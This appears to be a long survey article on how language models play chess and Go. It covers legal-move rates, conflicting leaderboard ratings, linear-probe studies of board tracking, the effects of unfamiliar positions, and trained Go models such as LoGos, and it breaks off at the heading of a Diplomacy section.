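Many factors affect play in a full game, so Liu and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 separate positions and asked for one move in each. They repeated this test without the list of legal moves, and again in a "blindfold" version, where the model saw only the moves so far, presented as a conversation averaging 47 turns.

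| Share of moves that were legal | FEN and legal-move list | FEN only | Blindfold, no list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The blindfold version directly tests state tracking, and all three reasoning models did worse on it. Liu and colleagues read the replies of R1 and a ByteDance reasoning model and found that both tried to rebuild the board move by move, with more trouble in longer games. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move without rebuilding the board. Its rate of legal moves held steady, but the share of its moves among Stockfish's top three fell from 29.3% to 20.2%. A model can therefore keep making legal moves while tracking the position less well.

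Liu and colleagues also suggest that a list of legal moves can make models analyse positions less. Models without built-in reasoning often picked a move immediately when given the list, but compared several candidates and often chose better without it. Their example is a Sicilian Defence position in which White's d-pawn has advanced two squares and Black has captured it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B immediately chose a pawn advance when it had the list. Without the list, it wrote a page of analysis and developed a bishop, which Liu and colleagues consider the better move.

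Qwen3's longer analysis is not very convincing, though, because the model misread the board. White's standard move in this position is to recapture the pawn with the knight. Qwen3 considered this but rejected it because Black's queen would then take the knight. That capture is illegal because Black's own pawn on d6 blocks the queen's path.

The results from the thousand positions give the idea mixed support. Without the list, GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves more often (29.3% of the time, up from 25.9%), even though far more of its moves were illegal. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved, by about three percentage points. But Qwen3-235B, the model in the example, dropped from 24.9% to 17.0%. When only its legal moves are counted, it did about equally well with and without the list. A list may well cut deliberation short, but whether longer deliberation helps depends on how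 well the model reads the board.

Training on chess also reduced illegal moves. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on selected moves from their games and then rewarded it for moves that Stockfish approved. When the prompt didn't list the legal moves, training raised the model's share of legal moves from 9.8% to 87.6%. Adding the list raised the untrained model's share to 96.2%.

### The newest ratings

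*ChessArena* appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025, and newer ones play much better. ChessBenchLLM tests recent models against engines with known Lichess ratings, including several versions of Maia, and records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal.

| Model (reasoning effort) | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal first attempts |
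|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 345 | 223–468 | 48 | 92.8% |

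The leading models' intervals overlap too much to settle their order. The gap between them and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed third in the August 2025 exhibition, is far too large to be due to chance.

The finding that no general-purpose model can beat Maia-1100 is also out of date. In ChessBenchLLM's game log for 5 March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort checkmated Maia-1900, a stronger version, in all six of their listed games without making an illegal move.

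Other models were still erratic. According to the log, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort checkmated the random player in 19 moves and, on the same day, forfeited another game to it at move 16 by making illegal moves.

Reasoning effort can affect results as much as the choice of model. ChessBenchLLM rates Gemini 3 Pro at 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort, and the share of its first attempts that were legal moves falls from 99.7% to 95.2%. A model's rating at one effort setting is therefore a poor predictor of its rating at another.

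### Why one model has several ratings

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating varies widely between leaderboards. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that collects test results, listed it at 1511 on the public leaderboard that grew out of *LLM CHESS* and at 1874 on the AI Chess Leaderboard (Doroshenko, 2026). A third site, ChessBench, which is separate from ChessBenchLLM, apparently rates it at 1149. That figure deserves some caution. It comes from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary with Claude.ai as its named author, and the abstract attributes to the top-rated model an illegal-move figure that the summary's own tables list for GPT-5.4.

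A spread of this size is not surprising. Part of the reason is that each rating system sets its own zero point, as the ratings of the same players in three systems show:

| Player | Kolasani and colleagues | ChessBenchLLM | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | −122 | 400 | 1524 |
| Maia-1100 | – | 1628 | 2220 |
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1334 | 1948 |

The random player's ratings differ by more than 1,600 points, even though it plays equally badly everywhere. ChessBenchLLM fixes its rating at 400, the lowest that Lichess allows. Liu and colleagues start every player at 1500 and update its rating based on its results. In a pool where many models forfeit, a player that always moves legally ends up near the middle.

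Subtracting a constant does not fully align the ratings, because the gaps between players also differ from one scale to another. Maia-1100 is 1,228 points above the random player on ChessBenchLLM but only 696 above it in *ChessArena*. The difference between sites also varies among the leading models. GPT-5 at medium effort, which led the *LLM CHESS* leaderboard before Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived, is rated 1087 there and 1085 on ChessBenchLLM, though the latter rating has an interval from 688 to 1482. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated more than 500 points higher on ChessBenchLLM than on *LLM CHESS*. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different pools are not comparable.

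A model's rating also depends on its opponents. o3's rating would have been 546 or 948 depending on which level of Dragon it had faced. The *LLM CHESS* leaderboard now combines games against Dragon with games against the random player, so its ratings also depend on how many games of each kind a model has played.

Harness differences can be just as large. When the prompt offered only the move action, o4-mini's implied lead over the random player rose from 176 to 585 points. This gain of about 400 points is larger than the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's two lower ratings, but the estimate is rough because one more loss under the new prompt would have reduced it by over 100 points.

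Chess puzzles test models without opponents or rating pools. Epoch AI (2025), a research group, gives models single positions in FEN, each with one best move. The highest score was below 40% when the test came out in December 2025. It is now 79%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 51% and OpenAI's December 2025 model, evidently GPT-5.2, scores 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger over whole games, however. ChessBenchLLM rates GPT-5.2 at 1072 at high effort, about 1,100 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, although both models' first attempts at a move are legal 99.7% of the time. The two tests may have used different reasoning settings, but a gap that wide suggests that success at finding the best move in one position is a poor guide to how well a model plays a whole game.

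## Where untrained chess skill comes from

Ratings measure how well a model plays chess, but they don't explain how a program built to continue text learned to play. The explanation affects what to expect in the middle of a game. A model that relies on familiar positions should get worse when they run out, while one that tracks the board accurately should be able to keep playing without them.

### The model that completed game records

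In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and users soon found that it played chess about as well as a good club player. It is a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives, rather than a chat model. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected it to the chess site Lichess and prompted it with an unfinished PGN game record that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. When the record ended with `1. e4`, the model continued with `e5`. Carlini's program then added the opponent's next move and asked for another continuation. Over a few thousand moves, the model made no illegal ones, even in positions that had never occurred online.

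The model's moves resembled those in recorded games, whether or not they were good. When Carlini played the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move, the model brought out its own king in reply. This is terrible chess, but opponents often answer the Bongcloud that way.

Acher, in *Debunking the Chessboard*, estimated the model's rating at about 1750 after playing it against weakened versions of Stockfish. Of 439 games, 70 (16%) ended in an illegal move, but Acher's list of them shows that few involved a misread board:

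| What the model wrote instead of a legal move | Games |
|---|---|
| A final result, such as "1-0", or the start of one | 53 |
| A pawn promotion without the new piece | 6 |
| The start of a comment | 5 |
| An ordinary move that the position did not allow | 6 |

Game records contain results and comments, so a program that continues them will sometimes write a result or comment of its own. In 48 of the games, the model was playing Black and wrote that White had won. Stockfish rated White as clearly winning in 44 of those. Only six of the 439 games (1.4%) ended with an ordinary illegal move.

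In Acher's tests, OpenAI's chat models did worse, including GPT-4, which was more capable at most other tasks. An older completion model, text-davinci-003, made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, so completing game records was not enough by itself to produce chess skill.

### Data, chat tuning and prompt format

In November 2024, a blogger who writes as Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest setting. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Dataconomy reports that a small Llama model from Meta lost all 50 of its games, and that much larger models from Meta and Alibaba did only slightly better.

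Some readers suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, and one commenter on Dynomight's newsletter offered to bet on it. Carlini's experiments make this unlikely, because the model answered the Bongcloud by bringing out its own king, which an engine would not do.

*Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a link post, lists four other explanations that Dynomight proposed. Chat tuning, the further training that turns a completion model into an assistant, might destroy a chess ability that large models otherwise have. OpenAI might have trained on more chess games. Some model designs might suit chess better than others. Or chess might compete with other training data, so that its share of the total matters.

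Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI says that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN format, restricted to players rated 1800 or higher. This is only indirect evidence about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but similar data would explain why that model played so much better than those of OpenAI's competitors. "Untrained" is also a loose description, because OpenAI selected chess games by the players' strength even though it did not build GPT-4 to play chess.

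Data can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-4 chat model had these games in its training data and still played badly. Chat tuning can't be the whole explanation either, because the completion versions in the other developers' model families had no comparable advantage over the chat versions.

Dynomight's follow-up experiments, which Willison summarises, suggested that the format of the conversation affects how well a chat model plays. GPT-4o, a chat model, played almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct when Dynomight gave it three examples, each a game record with a legal next move, and had it repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. Chat tuning had evidently not destroyed the ability, since prompting could recover so much of it. The most plausible account is that models get the skill from game records, and the format determines how much of it they use. The effects of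 prompt format in the *LLM CHESS* experiments also fit this account.

### Reading a board out of a model

A model could learn to continue game records by memorising common sequences or by working out where the pieces are. Researchers can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it reads text. If the model keeps track of the board, these numbers should encode the position.

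Adam Karvonen studied the origin of this skill with Chess-GPT, a model trained only to predict the next character in PGN records. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf recounts that nobody gave the model the rules, yet it reached a rating of about 1300, and that Karvonen could recover the board position from its activations with linear probes.

A linear probe is a very simple program that a researcher trains separately from the model. For each of the 64 squares there are 13 possibilities: six white pieces, six black pieces, or nothing. The probe gives each possibility a score,

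score = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted on positions with known contents. The possibility with the highest score is the probe's guess. A weighted sum cannot work out the rules of chess, so if the guesses are right in new games, the model must have done most of the work of tracking the pieces.

But the model may not use that information when it chooses a move. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on chess games and had an opponent steer each game towards positions where the probe would get the board wrong. This was a weak way to cause illegal moves, and against some models it worked less well than having the opponent play the moves to which the model gave the highest probability. It should have been effective if the models chose their moves from the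 board that the probe recovers.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a model to predict moves from 16 million Lichess games. Of the illegal moves it made, 81% were also illegal on the board that the probe recovered from its activations. In those cases, the activations contained enough information to rule the move out.

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the recovered boards play no causal role in most of their models. That may be too strong, because they probed only the last layer, and a model could use a board in an earlier layer and then discard it. They also cite researchers who argue that the recovered board does affect a model's moves in Othello, a simpler game. Still, a successful probe is not enough to show that a model will choose moves that fit the board.

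### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

Changing how familiar a position is, while keeping it legal, tests more directly whether a model uses the board. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct tactical puzzles in two versions, one with the real game that led to the position and one with a legal but absurd game that ended in the same position. The model solved about half as many puzzles with the absurd games as with the real ones.

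An engine would play the same move in both cases. Carlini suggests two reasons why the model did not. The strange moves may have corrupted its internal representation of the board, or they may have made the record look like a game between weak players, which a good imitator would continue with weak moves. If the second explanation is right, one blunder could make the next more likely even when the model is tracking the pieces correctly.

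Balogh and Jelasity tested unfamiliar openings on a larger scale. Their models trained on the largest datasets, including the Lichess model, chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games, which is the usual measure. They then had the Lichess model play Black in a thousand games from each kind of opening below, against three kinds of opponent. The table gives the share of games in which the model attempted an illegal move.

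| Opening before the test | Opponent plays random moves | Opponent plays the model's own likeliest moves | Opponent tries to provoke illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from training games | 11% | 29% | 38–39% |
| 10 random moves per player | 24% | 20% | 67% |
| 20 random moves per player | 36% | 24% | 79% |
| 30 random moves per player | 50% | 35% | 86% |

Illegal moves became more than four times as common against a random opponent. When the opponent played the model's own preferred moves, the strange openings made little difference. Balogh and Jelasity think that models trained on good games tend to steer play back towards familiar positions, which makes them look more reliable than they are. Many of the models also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. A model that applied the rules would not have become less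 reliable at that point, because the rules stay the same however long the game lasts.

These models were trained only on chess, but *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar pattern in the general-purpose models GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the least familiar positions, at least 70% of each model's moves were illegal, and the average move lost 7.79 times as much, by a chess engine's evaluation, as in the most familiar positions. The GPT-5 figures apparently come from a low reasoning setting, since the paper examines greater reasoning effort separately.

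### Turning the board around

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked whether models evaluate equivalent positions consistently. They removed the pawns from positions reached by random play and rotated the board by 180 degrees. Without pawns, which move in only one direction, and without castling, rotation doesn't change who is winning. For a white king and rook against a black king, the piece placement in FEN changes like this:

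`4k3/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3` → `3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/3k4`

The new string is the old one written backwards. For a program that reads the board square by square, it is no harder.

All six models failed the consistency test. Hu and colleagues counted evaluations of a position before and after rotation as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns. The best model met this standard for 10.6% of 500 pairs, and the worst for 1.6%. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation, nearly always on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was an extra king, though every position had exactly one king of each colour.

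The models were much more consistent on left–right mirror images, which keep each side's pieces at its usual end of the board. DeepSeek Chat gave consistent evaluations for 76.0% of mirrored pairs and GPT-5.1 for 73.2%. When Hu and colleagues described ordinary positions in words instead of FEN, GPT-5.1 was consistent 97.4% of the time. So the models could do more than recognise one exact string, but their evaluations depended on the board looking roughly normal.

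They also accepted impossible positions. Hu and colleagues told the models to reject illegal positions, such as one with two white kings, and gave them 500 of these. DeepSeek Chat rejected only 44.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only one of the six models that reasoned before answering, rejected 96.0%. This suggests that reasoning may help, but one model is weak evidence, especially as its evaluations of legal positions were among the least accurate.

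Models probably read boards in real games better than the rotation result suggests. Positions with the pawns removed are unusual even before rotation, and in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king stood on one of the two rows furthest from its starting square.

### Questions and puzzles

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) divides chess understanding into five categories, with 3,500 questions in all. Structural questions cover the rules and the contents of the board. Motif questions ask for patterns such as pins and forks. Short-tactics questions ask for the best move in a puzzle. Position-judgment questions ask for an engine's evaluation, and semantic questions ask for the comment that best describes a position.

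The structural questions bear most directly on where the skill comes from, because they require no strategy. Some give a position and up to 15 moves and ask for the resulting FEN. A model with a complete and usable representation of the board would get all of them right. Wen and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in all five categories, including this one, so the models of 2025 lacked such a representation.

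Newer models can handle positions they have never seen. Epoch AI generated its 100 puzzles by playing six random full moves and then letting Stockfish continue at varying strengths. It kept positions with a single best move that the player had missed, and discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture. None of the positions appears anywhere else, so memorised answers cannot explain the rise in the top score to 79%.

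Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, with US ratings of 2400 and 2035, solved 75%. The players' puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, and models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them. The best model, which scored 79% on the full set, would therefore probably score about 74% on the players' puzzles. This is roughly level with the best two players, though 20 puzzles is a small sample.

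Written reasoning probably accounts for much of the improvement. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, another 2026 paper, tests models on puzzles covering 20 kinds of tactic. On 14 of them, including forks, pins and mates in two, GPT-5 scored between 68% and 100%, and its chat version between 28% and 68%. A model that reasons at length can write down where the pieces are and try out moves, while one that answers immediately has to do this in its activations, if it does it at all.

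### An engine's network inside a language model

Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, built a chess model called Queen by connecting SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model, to a neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network reads the position, and added layers let the language model use the network's activations while writing.

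Bhaskar and colleagues first trained these connections with questions about the board, the legal moves, and the position after up to eight further moves. Queen then answered at least 96% of new questions correctly. After training on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a rating of 1782. In seven further rounds, Queen analysed the positions after its own candidate moves, and a second language model combined the analyses. Queen then learned from the results that Stockfish did not reject. Its rating rose to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster on Lichess. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071.

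To find out which parts mattered, Bhaskar and colleagues took the early version rated 1782 and removed one part at a time:

| Early version of Queen | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Written list of pieces in place of the engine's network | 514 | 9.7% |
| Engine's network, but no training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

Both reduced versions lost all 32 of their games. The test assigns a rating of 514 to any player that does so, and their true strength could be lower. The gap between 514 and 2697 does not measure the value of the engine's network, because the reduced versions never went through the seven rounds of improvement.

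The last row of the table fits what Balogh and Jelasity found with probes. The version in that row received a strong engine's account of the position at every move but could not use it, because nobody had trained it to read the account. The version given a written list of every piece's location had trained on the board questions, but a model of that size could not turn the text into playable moves.

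Much larger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, can play at a level that few amateurs reach without a built-in chess engine. However, their ratings are weak evidence of how well they play unfamiliar positions, because Bhaskar and colleagues started every game from one of two very common openings.

### What should happen after the opening

If a model depends mainly on familiar patterns, its play should deteriorate once the position no longer resembles those in its training data, which could happen as early as move three after a bizarre opening. Supplying the exact position every turn would not prevent this, because the model's errors would not come from losing track of the position. They should often be moves that are typical of similar positions but wrong or illegal in the current one.

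If a language model instead tracks the board only partially, it may lose track of a piece at any point while following a list of moves, and the mistake then persists. The chance that it has the board wrong would add up over the game, like the chance of an illegal move. Its play would decline gradually, and supplying the current position would largely prevent this. A strange opening would do little harm as long as the position stayed simple.

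The results of the August 2025 exhibition fit the explanation that models falter in unfamiliar positions better than the explanation that they lose track of the board. The harness gave the models the current position on every turn, yet some, such as DeepSeek R1, still opened sensibly and then invented facts about the board. But middlegames are harder than openings for everyone, because more pieces are in contact and fewer moves are safe. A weak player who had memorised some openings would probably also decline after move ten, so the decline could occur without any special weakness in unfamiliar positions.

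Pure recall cannot plausibly explain the skill of even GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could play whole games legally after Acher had started them with random moves. For the models of 2023 to 2025, especially those answering without written reasoning, the evidence fits a board representation that worked well in ordinary positions and badly in odd ones. Results on Epoch AI's puzzles suggest that the best current models depend much less on familiarity, but each puzzle requires only one move, so the results don't show whether this holds over a whole game.

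An experimenter could use whole games to test whether a model's errors come from unfamiliar positions or difficult ones. The same model would play from standard openings and from random ones, with the position supplied every turn, and the experimenter would compare its errors in positions that a chess engine rates as equally hard. If the errors came much earlier after random openings, unfamiliarity would be the cause. If they appeared at the same level of difficulty in both, the model would have reached the limit of its chess skill.

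## Playing Go

Go is another way to study why models falter in the middle of a game. Its rules are simpler than those of chess, but models have probably been trained on far less text about it, and the board can be harder to reconstruct from a record of the moves.

### Stones, liberties and captures

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a 19×19 grid, and stones never move once placed. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. Most rule sets forbid suicide, a move that leaves the player's own group without liberties and captures nothing. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. At the end, the player whose stones and surrounded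 points cover more of the board wins.

*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives models a game as a list of moves, in which `141.X-J7` means that Black (X) placed the 141st stone on J7. Until the first capture, this list is easier to follow than a chess record because every stone stays where it was played. Captures make it harder to follow because the list doesn't show which stones come off. Suppose White has a lone stone on D4, and Black has stones on C4, E4 and D3. When Black plays D5, the white stone comes off, but the record shows only `X-D5`, so a reader has to count liberties to notice the capture.

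A capture in Go can remove twenty stones, whereas a capture in chess removes one piece, which PGN marks with an "x". A reader who misses a twenty-stone capture has twenty intersections wrong. The capture also shifts the score by about forty points, because one player loses the area the stones held and the other gains it. White's usual compensation for moving second is only 7.5 points, so misreading one group can easily decide a game.

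Illegal moves are a less reliable sign in Go than in chess that a player has lost track of the board. In the mid-game positions used in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026), about 296 of the 361 points are legal moves, so a player choosing a point at random would play legally 82% of the time. A Go player who has lost track of the board usually makes a legal move that achieves nothing, whereas a chess player soon attempts an illegal one.

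### Complete games

Zommers's *LLM Go Tournament* had four models play through a text-only interface. Each model was allowed three illegal attempts per game and lost automatically after using them up. This is much stricter than the Kaggle chess rule, which allows four attempts at each move. A model that errs independently on 5% of its moves and makes 100 moves in a game has a 74% chance of making more than three errors. Under the Kaggle rule, it would forfeit about one such game in 1,600.

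The last column below gives Zommers's estimate, from the final board positions, of how many points the match winner was ahead.

| Match winner | Opponent | Games | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | GPT-4o | 4–0 | +19 |
| o4-mini | Grok 4 Fast | 3–2 | −61.1 |
| Grok 4 Fast | DeepSeek R1 | 4–1 | −46.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini | 3–2 | +39.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | 3–2 | −32.6 |

In three of the five matches, the winner was behind on the board. Zommers describes one such game, in which Grok 4 Fast opened better than o4-mini and held the better position, then forfeited through illegal moves. o4-mini and R1 also sometimes resigned, which may have had a similar effect. The point margins should be read with some caution because the same results list shows the Go engine KataGo beating a weak program 5–0 while 234 points behind, which must be a sign error.

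The weak program, Wally, was written in 1981 to run in one kilobyte of memory, and it beat GPT-4o in all ten of their games. Zommers estimates that even the strongest model is below 500 Elo, in the bottom 5% of players. The estimate is a rough guess for the three reasoning models because all their listed games were against other language models.

Stronger models do better on a small board. Lunt (2025), in *LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3*, ran a tournament on a 9×9 board in which everyone played each opponent once. GPT-5 won four of its five games, losing only to a human beginner. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 won two each, as many as a player that moved at random.

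Few full-size games of Go have been played with the models of 2026. In *BotzoneBench*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a Go player from language models but left Go out of their benchmark because it often led to "reasoning breakdowns, timeouts, or invalid decisions" late in the game. They kept chess and seven other games. The Game Arena expansion that Kelly announced did not include Go either.

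### Training a language model to play Go

Ma and colleagues measured Go skill with 1,000 positions, each given as a list of moves. KataGo generates up to ten candidate moves for each position, and an answer counts as correct if it is one of them. For comparison, they tested versions of KataGo that imitate human players of a given rank. Go ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a novice to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

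| Player | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| Imitation of an 18-kyu beginner | 67.4% |
| Imitation of a 1-dan amateur | 79.7% |
| Imitation of a 9-dan player | 87.8% |
| LoGos (32 billion parameters) | 88.6% |

The general-purpose models did far worse than the imitation beginner, though a random legal move would be right only about 3% of the time. R1 also did much worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *ChessArena*'s blindfold test, which likewise withheld the board, so part of the problem may be difficulty following a move list. The notation may also have lowered the models' scores. Go records usually use the SGF format, which writes P15 as `oe`, and chess results show that an unfamiliar format can make a model look weaker than it is.

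LoGos, the best player in the table, is a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model that Ma and colleagues trained on Go in two stages. In the first stage, they had KataGo analyse ten million positions from over five million games, and used a template to turn each analysis into text giving the player to move, several candidate moves with their likely continuations, and the best move. They trained the model to reproduce these texts, mixed with 100,000 human comments on games and with worked reasoning in mathematics and programming.

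In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers for each position and learned to favour those that scored above the group's average. KataGo's first choice earned up to 1 point, its second or third up to 0.8, and its fourth to tenth up to 0.6. Any other properly formatted answer earned 0.1. The score dropped slightly if the model misjudged its chance of winning. Accuracy rose from 60–70% to about 88%.

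Both stages mattered. Reinforcement learning alone never brought a model up to the imitation beginner's level. A smaller model trained on the written analyses reached 88%, but the same model stayed below 50% when Ma and colleagues replaced the analyses with answers alone.

Ma and colleagues conclude that LoGos plays about as well as a professional, but the accuracy figures can't establish this. With 1,000 positions, its 0.8-point lead over the imitation 9-dan player could easily be due to chance. Ma and colleagues also rewarded LoGos for matching KataGo, whereas the imitations copy people, and good human moves often differ from an engine's. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, strong amateurs chose KataGo's first choice only 39.5% of the time. The accuracy measure also counts all misses equally. At 88.6% accuracy, a player would make about nine moves outside the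 list in 80, and any of them could lose a large group or barely affect the game.

Ma and colleagues found that scores on the 1,000 positions correlated at 0.92 with Elo ratings from games among several players, which supports using the scores to measure playing strength. They also had LoGos play complete games against Golaxy-GiantElephant, which they rate as equal to a mid-level professional. In the game they examine most closely, LoGos held a clear advantage for 160 moves, then made several mistakes and lost within the next 40. One mistake was to answer Black's last move nearby when a more important point lay elsewhere. LoGos can apparently outplay a strong opponent for most of a game, but losing after such a long advantage is a serious failure of within-run consistency.

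The accuracy results show the same decline, with LoGos choosing worse moves as the list grew longer. Ma and colleagues call this the "context curse". They then repeated the training with a 19×19 grid of the current position added to each prompt, using 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty point. Accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves. This result comes from separate positions, so it does not show that the new version would have won the lost game.

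LoGos's explanations were less reliable than its moves. Strong amateurs judged 218 of 226 moves correct, but only 121 of those 218 came with a correct explanation. In 37 cases the explanation was wrong, and in the other 60 it was too vague to judge. A model's reasoning could easily mislead an observer who reads it to find out why the model played well.

### The order in which models search

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests models on life-and-death puzzles, in which the player must save or kill a group of stones. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once and filling either alone would be suicide. To solve a puzzle, the model must find a first move that works against every reply. The prompt gives the full position, so the model does not have to reconstruct it from a move list.

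Bai and colleagues used 200 puzzles at each of three levels, from beginner to strong amateur. In one version the model chooses the first move from four options, and in the open version it has to find the move itself.

| Correct first moves | Four options: Easy / Medium / Hard | Open: Easy / Medium / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% / 40% / 33% | 65% / 21% / 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% / 28% / 34% | 28% / 11% / 4% |
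| DeepSeek R1 | 32% / 26% / 34% | 17% / 8% / 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39% / 24% / 32% | 16% / 7% / 6% |
| Search without a trained network | 33% / 32% / 22% | 5% / 1% / 1% |
| KataGo | 97% / 75% / 58% | 49% / 46% / 43% |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so most models barely beat chance above the Easy level. Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher score than KataGo's on open Easy puzzles is probably misleading, because KataGo looks for the best move on the whole board, which may be outside the puzzle's corner. When restricted to the four options, KataGo solved nearly all the Easy puzzles.

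To study how models search, Bai and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each written solution into a tree. The branches from the root are the first moves that the model considered, and further branches are the replies it worked through. Human experts checked 300 trees and agreed with 93–98% of them, depending on the property. Each tree then receives a search score:

100 × (0.5(1 − *W*) + 0.3*F* + 0.2(1 − *R*))

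Here *W* is the share of the tree spent on wrong first moves, and *F* is 1 if the model examined the right move first and 0 otherwise. *R* is the number of first moves examined before the right one, divided by the total number examined. If the model examines the right move third of four and spends a quarter of the tree on it, the score is 12.5 + 0 + 10 = 22.5. If it examines the right move first and spends three quarters of the tree on it, the score is 87.5.

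On Medium puzzles, most models' written searches were about as well directed as a random search. A model that considered the four options in random order and gave each equal effort would average 32.5. Eight of the nine models in the main results scored between 30.1 and 33.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.3 and KataGo scored 73.9.

Models that wrote more did not reliably do better. On open Easy puzzles, R1 wrote about 14,600 tokens (fragments of text) per puzzle and V3.2 about 2,800, but they were nearly equally accurate. On open Medium puzzles, their search scores were nearly equal, at 7.6 and 7.4. Kimi K2.5 wrote the most. On open Medium puzzles, it considered 6.8 first moves on average, spent 93% of its effort on wrong ones, and examined the right one first only 8% of the time.

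These comparisons are between different models, so a given model might still benefit from more reasoning. Kimi K2.5 also had a limit of about 32,000 tokens and averaged 31,800 on open Hard puzzles. Many of its attempts probably hit the limit, which would lower its accuracy however well it searched.

Bai and colleagues read failed solutions and found that models had never considered the right move, assumed a weak reply from the opponent, or abandoned a good line too early. Some also lost track of stones and liberties in imagined positions. Giving a model the current board does not prevent that, because the model still has to update the board for every move it considers.

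Training on whole games may not teach this kind of search. Bai and colleagues gave LoGos one of their Easy puzzles, for which P15 and N14 are both correct, but it answered R4 and discussed the general direction of play. This is only one example, but the answer is consistent with LoGos's training, which rewarded good moves for the whole board.

### Training text, board or search

Language models seem worse at Go than at chess partly because the Go tests are older. R1 and GPT-4o also played chess badly, and in Lunt's experiment GPT-5 scored four out of five in both games. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are better evidence of a real gap. It ranks among the strongest language models in ChessBenchLLM's chess ratings, but it found only 21% of the moves in open Go puzzles meant for ordinary club players.

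Scarcer training text best explains the size of this gap. Training on Go raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on Ma and colleagues' positions from 1.4% to 88.1%, while practice without Go material left similar models below beginner level. Models learned little from bare answers, so the text has to explain moves as well as list them. Lunt's results are evidence against this explanation, since models did no better at familiar games than at newly invented ones, but the results rest on one game per pairing.

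Poor search is harder to separate from missing knowledge. A player that recognises the vital point will examine it first and get a high search score, even if the rest of its search is badly organised. Trained judgment can also do much without search, since KataGo's network alone picks the same move as its full search 74% of the time. Search probably matters most in close fights, where the remaining quarter of moves can decide whether a group lives.

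How the board is represented best explains why play gets worse as a game goes on. Go training taught LoGos to play strong moves early in the game, but it stayed accurate past move 200 only when the prompt included the board.

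## Diplomacy: keeping plans and promises through a negotiated game

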